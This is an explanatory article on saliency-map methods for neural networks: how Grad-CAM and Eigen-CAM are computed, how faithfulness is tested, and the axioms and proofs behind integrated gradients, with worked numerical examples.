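# The limits of Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM: missing axioms and how saliency maps are tested

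## How do Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM make a heatmap?

A saliency map, or heatmap, is an image-shaped grid of numbers. Each number is meant to measure how important one location in a picture was to a neural network's output. Software usually overlays the grid on the picture in colour, with red for the highest numbers. Researchers use these maps to check whether a network relied on sensible evidence, because the network returns only a label and a number. The best-known method for making them is Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). Muhammad and Yeasin proposed a simpler, related method in *Eigen-CAM* (2020).

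Grad-CAM is ten years old and still in everyday use. Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues call it the most used tool of its kind for convolutional networks, the type described below (*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, 2026). Pathology researchers use it to locate metastases, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that the maps may also highlight background or imaging artefacts. People also apply it to networks it was not made for. Wall, Wang and colleagues found 175 papers that had used Grad-CAM or a close relative on vision transformers, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and has no feature maps of the usual sort (*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, 2026). Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks.

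### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network turns this grid into a label through a series of simple arithmetic steps called layers. In a convolutional layer, the network slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath and adds up the products. The total is large where the picture resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge, and small elsewhere.

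These totals, arranged by the filter's position, form a feature map, which is the grid of activations that one filter produces for one image. A layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, and the next layer's filters slide over those maps instead of over pixels. Early filters tend to respond to edges and corners, and later ones to more complex shapes, such as wheels or ears. Training gradually adjusts the numbers in the filters, which are the network's weights, until the network labels most images in a large collection correctly.

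Between groups of layers, the network also shrinks the maps, typically by keeping only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block. VGG-16, a classifier that appears in most of the early work on heatmaps, starts from 224 by 224 pixels. *Learning in Wilson-Cowan model for metapopulation* (2024) describes how VGG-16's maps shrink to 56 by 56, then 28 by 28, then 14 by 14. Each layer in the final group of convolutional layers produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14.

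The end of the network turns the feature maps into a number called the class score for each class, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer". A formula called softmax then converts all the scores together into probabilities. Grad-CAM normally uses the score rather than the probability, because the probability of "tiger cat" can rise just because the score for "boxer" has fallen.

The gradient of a class score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation rises slightly and the others in its layer stay the same. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the cat score by 0.03, the gradient is 3. Software can compute the gradients for a whole layer in one backward pass through the network, so methods based on them need little computation. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can't reliably predict what would happen to the score if the activation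 dropped to zero.

### CAM: swapping two sums

Grad-CAM grew out of CAM (class activation mapping), a method for networks that end with global average pooling. Earlier networks ended with several layers in which every number fed into every number of the next layer, and these layers tended to overfit, or fit the training images too closely. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed replacing them with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average and passes on only the averages. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) noticed in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* that a class score from such a network can be split into contributions from each location in the feature maps.

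Suppose the last convolutional layer produces feature maps A₁, A₂ and so on, each with Z positions, and write Aₖ(i, j) for the activation in row i and column j of map k. For a given class, the final layer multiplies the average of each map by a learned weight wₖ and adds the results to get the score S:

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

The inner sum runs over positions and the outer sum over feature maps. Addition gives the same total in any order, so the sums can change places:

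S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [ Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j) ]

The square bracket now holds one number for each position. Those numbers are the class activation map, and their average is exactly the class score. (Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling as a sum instead of an average and dropped the constant that a final layer usually adds. Neither choice affects the pattern of the map.)

A made-up network with two feature maps of four positions each shows the arithmetic. The two maps have weights of 3 and −1 for "dog", and −1 and 2 for "cat".

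| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| CAM for "dog" | 12 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 (dog score) |
| CAM for "cat" | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 (cat score) |

CAM maps are class-specific. The same activations produce a dog map that peaks at the top left and a cat map that peaks along the bottom.

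CAM's drawback is that it requires the special ending. To use it on VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the network's final layers, add a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, and retrain the network. Its error rate on ImageNet, counting only its first guess, rose from 31.2% to 33.4%.

### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to make heatmaps for any convolutional network without changing its architecture or retraining it. Most networks have no single weight wₖ that ties a feature map to a class, so Grad-CAM uses an average gradient instead.

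1. Run the picture through the network, choose a class, and keep the feature maps of one convolutional layer, normally the last.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score S with respect to every activation in those maps.
3. Average the gradients of each feature map over all its positions. This gives one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, position by position.
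5. Set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. The map is now L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j)).
6. Enlarge the map to the size of the picture by interpolating between neighbouring values, then rescale it so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

In the made-up network, a small increase in one activation in feature map 1 raises that map's average by a quarter as much and the dog score by three quarters as much. The gradient of the dog score is therefore 0.75 at every position of map 1, and similarly −0.25 at every position of map 2. The weighted sum of the maps is 3, 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero and rescaling gives a "dog" heatmap of 1, 0, 0, 0.

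Before step 5, that is the CAM divided by four. In any network that ends in global average pooling and one layer of weights, the gradient equals wₖ/Z at every position, so Grad-CAM's weights match CAM's up to a constant that the rescaling removes. Selvaraju and colleagues prove this in an appendix and call Grad-CAM a generalisation of CAM. But in the unmodified VGG-16, the gradient generally differs from one position to the next, and step 3 discards the differences. They justify averaging the gradients and dropping negative values mainly by how well the resulting maps locate objects.

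Rescaling gives a map a peak of 1 whether its strongest value was 0.01 or 100. Readers can therefore use the colours to compare places within one picture, but not to tell whether the evidence for one class was stronger than the evidence for another.

The result is also coarse. At VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the heatmap has only 14 × 14 = 196 numbers for 50,176 pixels, or one for each square of 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth contours in published figures come from the interpolation in step 6, which adds no detail from the network. Each activation also depends on an area of the picture much wider than its own square, because every earlier layer combines values from neighbouring positions. Selvaraju and colleagues show a case where the map misses some bicycles, and suggest that the grid is too coarse for such thin objects.

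Other networks have even coarser grids. GoogLeNet's last feature maps measure 7 by 7. When Zhou and colleagues rebuilt it to end at 14 by 14, CAM's rate of failing to box the right object within five guesses fell from 49.3% to 43.0%. They attribute the improvement to the finer grid, which is plausible, but the rebuilt network also had an extra layer and was retrained.

### Eigen-CAM

Eigen-CAM uses neither gradients nor a class score. It treats the activations of one layer as a table O with a row for each position and a column for each feature map, which gives 196 rows and 512 columns for the last layer of VGG-16. Each row is a point in 512-dimensional space, and the first principal direction, v, is the direction through the origin for which the points' squared projections have the largest sum. Muhammad and Yeasin's map is the projection L = O · v, which has one number per position and which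 software then enlarges and rescales as before. Because no class enters the formula, the made-up network gives 4, 0, 0, 0 for both "dog" and "cat". *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) remarks that the map may therefore highlight whatever dominates the picture rather than what distinguishes a class.

### One formula, several questions

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on CAM-style methods and describes their common form as a weighted sum of feature maps, usually followed by a step that removes negative values. Most of the methods differ in where the weights come from. CAM takes them from the final layer, and Grad-CAM computes them by averaging gradients. Eigen-CAM also fits this form, with the coordinates of v as its weights.

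Some later variants get their weights by experiment. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a mask over the picture and takes the class score of the masked picture as the weight, which takes one run of the network per feature map. Ablation-CAM sets a feature map to zero and records how far the score drops. Other variants change what the map explains. Finer-CAM replaces the class score with the difference between two similar classes' scores, so its map shows what distinguishes, for example, one bird species from the species most like it. FAM uses no classes and maps what shaped the network's internal description of a picture, which is useful for recognising a person who was not in the training data.

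Eshghi and colleagues conclude that CAM-style maps are not interchangeable, because people now use them to answer several different questions. Two variants may disagree about the same picture without either being faulty. Even the name of a method may not specify how a map was made. For one standard vision transformer, Wall and colleagues counted well over 100 plausible ways to make a map that a paper could call Grad-CAM.

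### Faithfulness, localisation and looking convincing

Eshghi and colleagues mention ducks and water as a pair that networks easily entangle. Suppose a network has learned to recognise ducks mainly by the water around them. A heatmap that highlights the water then has high faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the network computed, but it shows the duck in the wrong place. Highlighting the duck instead would give good localisation, because the map would overlap the object that people have marked, but it would misrepresent how the network recognised the duck.

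Localisation is the easier of the two to measure. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the part of each Grad-CAM map above 15% of its maximum, drew a box round the largest connected piece, and compared it with a box that a person had drawn. They report an error of 56.5% on ImageNet with VGG-16, counting only the network's first guess, against 57.2% for CAM on the rebuilt network. Much of that error comes from wrong labels rather than the heatmap, because the rules also require the right label and VGG-16 got it wrong 30.4% of the time.

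A localisation score is evidence of faithfulness only if the network relies on the object. Arrighi and colleagues state that they make this assumption and trace it to the Grad-CAM paper. They also measured both properties on Grad-CAM maps for a network trained in two different ways. To measure faithfulness, they removed the highest-ranked pixels first and tracked the prediction, with lower scores being better. This score improved from 0.17 with the first kind of training to 0.10 with the second, while the share of maps whose brightest point lay on the object barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.85. They caution that the second network may just cope better with damaged pictures, in which case its maps need not be more faithful.

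An explanation can look convincing without reflecting how the network reached its answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the term plausibility for how convincing an explanation is to people. They write about networks that process language, but the argument also applies to images. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the network is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions with them, even though the highlighted words played no special part in the network's answer. Plausible but unfaithful explanations can do harm when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

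Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by eye whether a map was faithful would already understand the network and not need the map. They also reject human-made labels, because these record what people think the network should have used. The boxes in a localisation test are such labels.

They do not demand perfect faithfulness, however, because an explanation is a summary and must leave something out. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which networks and inputs. Selvaraju and colleagues similarly observe that a fully faithful explanation would describe the entire model, which takes far more than a grid of 196 numbers.

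### Heuristics and axioms

An attribution is the share of a network's output that a method assigns to one input feature, such as a pixel. Researchers have no reference answer for what a network relied on, so some first write down axioms, which are properties that any acceptable attribution must have, and then look for a method that provably satisfies them. A heuristic is a rule that people adopt because it seems reasonable and has worked in the cases they have tried, without a proof that its results meet any stated requirement.

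The standard example of the axiomatic approach comes from game theory. A team earns a sum of money and has to divide it among its members. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, lists four axioms for the division:

- **Dummy player:** a member who never adds anything to any group gets nothing.
- **Symmetry:** two members who always add the same amount get the same share.
- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole sum, less whatever an empty team would have earned.
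- **Linearity:** if the payoff is a weighted sum of two payoffs, each member's share is the same weighted sum of the two shares.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. It averages what a member adds over all the groups that member could join. Treating the pixels as the members and the class score as the money turns it into a way of making a saliency map. An exact calculation is impractical because it needs a run of the network for every subset of features, and even the 196 squares of a VGG-16 heatmap have about 10⁵⁹ subsets.

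Arrighi and colleagues write that Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM "work purely on heuristics", and Cai names reliance on heuristics as the shared weakness of CAM methods. Several of Grad-CAM's steps could have been different. One could take the largest gradient in each feature map instead of the average, or multiply gradients and activations position by position before adding, as a variant called HiResCAM does. A heuristic can still have good properties, and Cai derives Grad-CAM's formula, after the fact, from an approximation to the Shapley value. But a reader who knows only the steps cannot tell which properties the maps are guaranteed to have. Integrated gradients, which *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes as satisfying key axioms, was instead designed to meet requirements set in advance.

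## What axioms does integrated gradients satisfy?

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned to axioms in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because every experiment they could think of failed to separate faults in the attribution method from faults in the network or in the altered pictures. If a tester alters the pixels that a method ranks highest and the network's score falls, the method may have found the right pixels, or the altered picture may be unlike the training images. Scoring a map against hand-drawn boxes did not settle the matter either. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, the attributions also fell on the leaf, which the network may really have used.

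A proof that a method satisfies an axiom covers every network and picture that meets the proof's conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes a statement such as "integrated gradients satisfies completeness" as a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about a particular dataset.

F(x) is one output of a network, such as a class score, for an input x with features x₁, x₂ and so on. In a colour picture, each feature is one of a pixel's three colour values. The baseline x′ is a second input that represents the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for object recognition, and they compare using a baseline to the way people assign blame by asking what would have happened without the supposed cause. An attribution gives each feature a share of the difference between F(x′) and F(x).

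### The axioms

Imagine a network that prices car insurance. Its baseline is a standard driver, who pays $500.

- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Suppose a driver matches the standard one except for a past accident, and pays $700. Only the accident can explain the extra $200, so it must get some of the credit.
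- **Dummy property:** a feature on which the output does not depend gets zero. If the network ignores the colour of the car, the colour should not appear among the reasons for the price.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Networks often have more weights than they need, so two training runs can end with different weights and identical prices for every possible driver. The reasons for a driver's price should not depend on which run the insurer used.
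- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). If a driver pays $800, they add up to $300, and each one is an amount of money.
- **Linearity:** if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Suppose the insurer averages two networks, and the accident gets $100 from one and $200 from the other. It should get $150 overall.
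- **Symmetry:** two features get the same attribution if swapping their values never changes the output, they have equal values in the input, and they have equal values in the baseline. A network might simply add up last year's accidents and those of the year before. For a driver with one in each year, measured against a baseline of none, the two years should count equally.

The last three axioms and the dummy property closely resemble the four axioms behind the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues treat sensitivity and implementation invariance as fundamental and judge earlier methods by them.

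### Why the plain gradient fails

In a linear model, a feature's weight times its value is exactly its contribution to the output. A deep network's gradient plays a similar role to the weight, which makes it a natural starting point for attribution. But the gradient describes the function only at the input, where the function may have flattened out.

Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has a single feature:

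f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1. Above 1, the ReLU outputs zero, so f stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x is the only feature that could have caused the change. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so x gets no credit, even when the gradient is multiplied by the feature's value. The gradient therefore violates the sensitivity axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the same weakness makes gradient maps of real pictures highlight irrelevant features.

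### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients avoids the problem by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline, the image brightens from black to the original. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the factor in front is the total change in the feature.

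In the single-feature example, the point moving along the path is at 2t. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

That agreement follows from completeness, which has a short proof. Let g(t) = F(x′ + t(x − x′)) be the network's output along the path, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule,

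g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′))

We integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′), and the right side becomes the sum of the attributions.

Integrated gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, because two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients. It satisfies the dummy property because a feature that never affects the output has a gradient of zero everywhere. Linearity holds because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Symmetry holds because two interchangeable features that are equal in both the baseline and the input stay equal along the straight line between them, so they have equal gradients there and get equal attributions. Sensitivity follows from completeness. If only one feature differs from the baseline, every other feature has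 xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets zero attribution, so the one that changed gets the whole difference in output.

To see how integrated gradients divides credit between two features, let F = x₁ · x₂, with the input at (2, 3) and the baseline at (0, 0). The path from the baseline to the input consists of the points (2t, 3t), with t going from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 3t along the path and averages 1.5, so x₁ gets 2 × 1.5 = 3. The gradient with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is 2t and averages 1, so x₂ gets 3 × 1 = 3. These attributions add up to the output, 6. Multiplying the gradient at the input by the feature values would instead give each feature 6, for a total of 12.

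The completeness proof needs more care for real networks, because ReLU has a kink at zero and no gradient there. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and rises from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness when F has a limit on its steepness and a gradient at almost every point of the path. A path that runs along a kink can violate the gradient condition. For F = max(x₁, x₂), the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies entirely on the kink, so the formula is undefined there.

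### Computing it

Software replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. For x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3), 20 points give each feature an attribution of 3.15 instead of 3, and 300 points give 3.01. They used 100 to 1,000 points for a translation network, whose output is highly nonlinear.

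Completeness also helps check the calculation, since more points are needed if the attributions do not add up to roughly F(x) − F(x′). With 20 points, the attributions in the product example add up to 6.3 instead of 6. Integrated gradients computes a gradient at each point, whereas Grad-CAM computes only one in total.

For an image, Sundararajan and colleagues combine the attributions of each pixel's three colour values into one number per pixel, so the map is much finer than a Grad-CAM map.

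Completeness also makes the attributions easier to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the score itself. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, they could report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs −3%. In a related network, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. This led them to discover that the architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs, a fault the axioms had not predicted.

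### Which methods break which axiom?

Sundararajan and colleagues found that several popular methods broke one of their two fundamental axioms. They did not examine Grad-CAM.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. Both avoid the flat-gradient problem by using larger steps in place of gradients. DeepLIFT, for example, compares how much each unit's output and input changed between the baseline and the actual input. But both methods break implementation invariance. The demonstration uses two small networks:

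A = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two compute the same function, because their inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are 0. The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

In network A, the quantity inside the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1, a change of 2, while the output changes by 1. DeepLIFT therefore passes back half of every contribution. The change of 3 in x₁ becomes 1.5, and the contribution of −1 from x₂ becomes −0.5. In network B, the inner quantity goes from 0 to 1 and the output changes by the same amount, so DeepLIFT passes back each contribution in full. x₁ gets 2, the change in ReLU(x₁ − 1), and x₂ gets −1.

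| | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, network A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, network B | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, network A | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, network B | 2 | −1 | 1 |

LRP also gives the two networks different attributions. True gradients obey the chain rule, so they do not depend on how a network splits a calculation into steps. DeepLIFT uses differences over larger changes, which do not obey the chain rule in general. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients as the changes in the input become small.

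Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two other backward-pass methods, violate the sensitivity axiom. In network A with x₁ fixed at 3, raising x₂ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0. Yet both methods always assign x₂ an attribution of zero, because the backpropagated signal reaching ReLU(x₂) is negative and they discard it.

LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input. It satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the network's outputs, but it can't guarantee sensitivity because those outputs may be constant throughout the region it samples.

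These counterexamples are tiny, purpose-built networks. They prove that a method lacks a guarantee, but they don't measure how often or how badly it fails on photographs.

### Cost sharing and the claim of uniqueness

Integrated gradients is the same calculation as the Aumann-Shapley method for sharing costs, which the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published decades earlier, in 1974. Suppose two towns share a waterworks, and F(x₁, x₂) is the cost of supplying them with the amounts x₁ and x₂. Imagine both demands growing in proportion from zero to their full size. At each moment, supplying one more unit to a town would increase the total cost by some amount. For every unit it uses, each town pays the average of that increase over the whole period of growth. In integrated gradients, the features replace the towns, the network's output replaces the cost, and the baseline replaces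 zero demand.

The straight line matters because other paths can give different attributions. A path method follows a chosen path from the baseline to the input and credits each feature with the change in output caused by moving that feature. For x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3) with baseline (0, 0), raising x₁ to 2 first leaves the output at 0, and then raising x₂ to 3 brings it to 6, so x₂ gets all 6. The opposite order gives all 6 to x₁.

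The Shapley value averages over every such order, which here gives 3 each, the same as integrated gradients. The two methods disagree on other functions, such as min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole straight line from baseline to input, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. Their main objections to the Shapley value are that it takes a lot of computation and that it uses mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

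"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argued for integrated gradients in two steps. It cited a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman to claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy property, linearity and completeness. It then offered a proof that, among methods with a single path, only the one that uses a straight line preserves symmetry. Later work found a gap in each step.

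### What the proof left out

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) examined the use of Friedman's theorem. The theorem is about costs that start at zero and never fall when someone demands more, and it considers only rules under which nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption suits a neural network, because raising a pixel's brightness can lower a class score, so attributions must sometimes be negative.

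Without those assumptions, the claim is false if "path" means a monotone path, as in Friedman's theorem, along which no feature reverses direction. Lundstrom and colleagues again use F = x₁ · x₂, now with the baseline at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 0). Their path goes up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 on the second, where only x₁ changes, and falls back to 0 on the third, where only x₂ changes. The attributions are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. This method satisfies all four axioms, but no monotone path or average of monotone paths could give that result, because x₂ and the output both stay at 0 on every monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

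A detour can even break sensitivity. For example, on the same path, F = x₁ − x₁ · x₂ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The output stays at 0 while x₁ rises, because x₂ is 1, and increases only when x₂ comes back down. So x₂ gets all the credit although its value is the same in the baseline and the input, and x₁ gets none. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues clarify that this holds for monotone paths, including the straight line, but not for attribution methods in general.

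The fix is an extra axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no feature may get a negative attribution. The detour to (1, 0) violates this axiom, because the output x₁ · x₂ is constant along every direct route but x₂ still gets an attribution of −1. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy property and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a monotone path method or an average of several.

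The proof turns the network into a cost function. A smooth function on a bounded region has a limited slope, so adding a steep enough linear function produces a sum that never decreases. Friedman's theorem applies to that sum, and linearity then allows the linear part to be subtracted. The result also holds for ReLU networks, provided that the paths almost never run along kinks.

Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether path methods, with detours allowed, are the only methods that satisfy the original axioms. Those axioms alone permit strange attributions. For x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), a path that circles the unit square ten times clockwise and then goes straight to (1, 1) gives 10.5 to x₁ and −9.5 to x₂. The total is still 1, as completeness requires.

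The gap in the symmetry step is easier to see. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, so it does not constrain the attributions for x₁ · x₂ at (2, 3). Lerma and Lucas construct a rule that bends the path depending on how much the two features' values differ. The path is straight whenever the symmetry axiom applies. At (2, 3), their path is x₁ = t + t² and x₂ = 2t + t², which gives x₁ an attribution of about 3.17 and x₂ about 2.83, while a straight path gives 3 each. They admit that the rule is artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line. But it satisfies the 2017 axioms, so integrated gradients is not the only method that does.

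### Axioms that do single it out

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025; first circulated in 2023) gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies.

One set keeps the original argument and adds affine scale invariance, which means that a change of units must not change the attributions. For example, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusting the network to match should not change the feature's attribution. Lerma and Lucas's rule violates this axiom. Measuring x₁ in units two-thirds the size makes its value 3 and removes the bend. Each feature then gets 3, although only the units have changed.

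The new axiom fills the gap because it allows features to be expressed in different units. For any input and baseline, we can choose units so that every feature that changes goes from 0 to 1. All those features then have equal values at both ends, so symmetry forces the path to be straight, and it stays straight when converted back to the original units. However, the theorem assumes that the method uses a single monotone path, and this assumption excludes averages over paths, such as the Shapley value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider single paths because they require the least computation.

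The other three sets do not assume a path at all.

| Distinctive requirement | What it demands | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | With a baseline of zero, if the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's share is proportional to its value | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity |
| Symmetric monotonicity | If the output responds to one feature at least as strongly as to another everywhere between baseline and input, the first gets at least as much per unit of change, even when the two belong to different networks | Linearity, completeness, dummy property; for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity or an adapted version of the requirement |
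| Sharing by exponent | In a product of powers, measured from the baseline, each feature's share is proportional to its exponent | As polynomials approximate a smooth function more closely, their attributions approach the function's own |

The choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley value depends on requirements like these. For F = (x₁ + x₂)³, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), the output is 64. Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, so it splits the output in the ratio 1 to 3, giving x₁ 16 and x₂ 48. The Shapley value gives them 19 and 45. The difference is larger for x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ with a baseline of zero, where integrated gradients follows the exponent rule and gives x₁ 100/101 of the output, while the Shapley value gives each feature half.

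Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the exponent rule fairer in such a case, but they concede that proportionality looks more natural for dividing costs among investors than for explaining a network. They also doubt that a single best attribution method exists, because researchers have shown that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property. They think the axioms that distinguish integrated gradients indicate when it is the better choice, and that other settings may require properties it lacks.

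Recent work has largely kept the integral but questioned the choice of path. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proposes a path method that accounts for how features influence one another, and checks it against each of the familiar axioms. The method satisfies all but one, some only under extra conditions.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, separate the choice of a path from the division of credit along it. They prove that, for a fixed path, the Aumann-Shapley integral is the only rule that satisfies linearity, completeness, a version of the dummy property and some technical conditions. One of those conditions is that a feature's attribution depends only on the changes in output that the feature itself produces along the path.

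Their theorem does not determine which path to use. They choose one by a separate principle, finding the most efficient way to transform a simple reference distribution, such as random noise, into the distribution of real pictures. In the ideal case, the resulting path is again a straight line. The method then amounts to integrated gradients with a different baseline for each picture, determined by the transformation.

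## What justifies Grad-CAM's formula?

Selvaraju and colleagues gave a brief reason for each step of Grad-CAM, then relied mainly on experiments. Integrated gradients, by contrast, has proofs about its attributions.

### The reasons for each step

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Deeper layers respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers at the end of VGG-16 discard the patterns' positions. The last convolutional layer is the deepest one that keeps them. The Grad-CAM paper also tested earlier layers of VGG-16 and of AlexNet, an older classifier, and found that the maps located objects progressively less well.

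The Grad-CAM paper offers one remark to justify averaging the gradients, that the resulting weight is a "partial linearization" of the rest of the network. Linearising a network means approximating it near the given picture by a weighted sum, in which each activation's weight is its gradient. Under that approximation, each activation contributes its own gradient times its own value, which doesn't justify using the same weight at every position of a feature map.

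Grad-CAM drops negative values because the map is meant to show only evidence for the class, and because negative positions probably belong to objects of other classes.

An appendix compares these choices with alternatives by localisation error on ImageNet, counting only the network's first guess:

| Version | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Standard Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| Largest gradient instead of the average | 59.96% |
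| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Gradients computed as in guided backpropagation | 59.14% |
| Gradients computed as in deconvolutional networks | 83.95% |
| Negative values kept in the map | 74.98% |

Removing negative values matters a great deal for drawing boxes, while averaging the gradients beats taking their maximum by only 0.3 points. Two alternatives, absolute gradients and guided gradients, did better than the standard version. Selvaraju and colleagues still preferred ordinary gradients, because absolute values made the maps look slightly worse and guided gradients made them less class-specific. These reasons are sensible, but they mean that Selvaraju and colleagues didn't choose the formula by a single criterion.

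### Where the formula has a proof

The proof that Grad-CAM generalises CAM covers only networks that end in global average pooling and one layer of weights. In these networks, the gradients within each feature map are identical, so their average equals their maximum and median, and the proof is no reason to choose the average. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proves that CAM, Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and the paper's own XGrad-CAM all produce the same map in these networks.

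*End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) gives another result that depends on architecture. In a network designed to reserve a group of feature maps for each class, Grad-CAM's map for a class is the average of the feature maps in that class's group.

Global average pooling is now common, and Cai lists ResNet, EfficientNet, MobileNet and the Swin Transformer among the networks that use it. In these networks, CAM's justification also applies to Grad-CAM, provided that the software takes the activations immediately before the pooling. Cai points out that these are usually not the output of the last convolutional layer, because a normalisation step and a ReLU typically come between that layer and the pooling. At the convolutional layer, the gradients can differ between positions, and Grad-CAM is no longer equivalent to CAM. The two methods are also not equivalent for the unmodified VGG-16, the network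 used in most of the original experiments.

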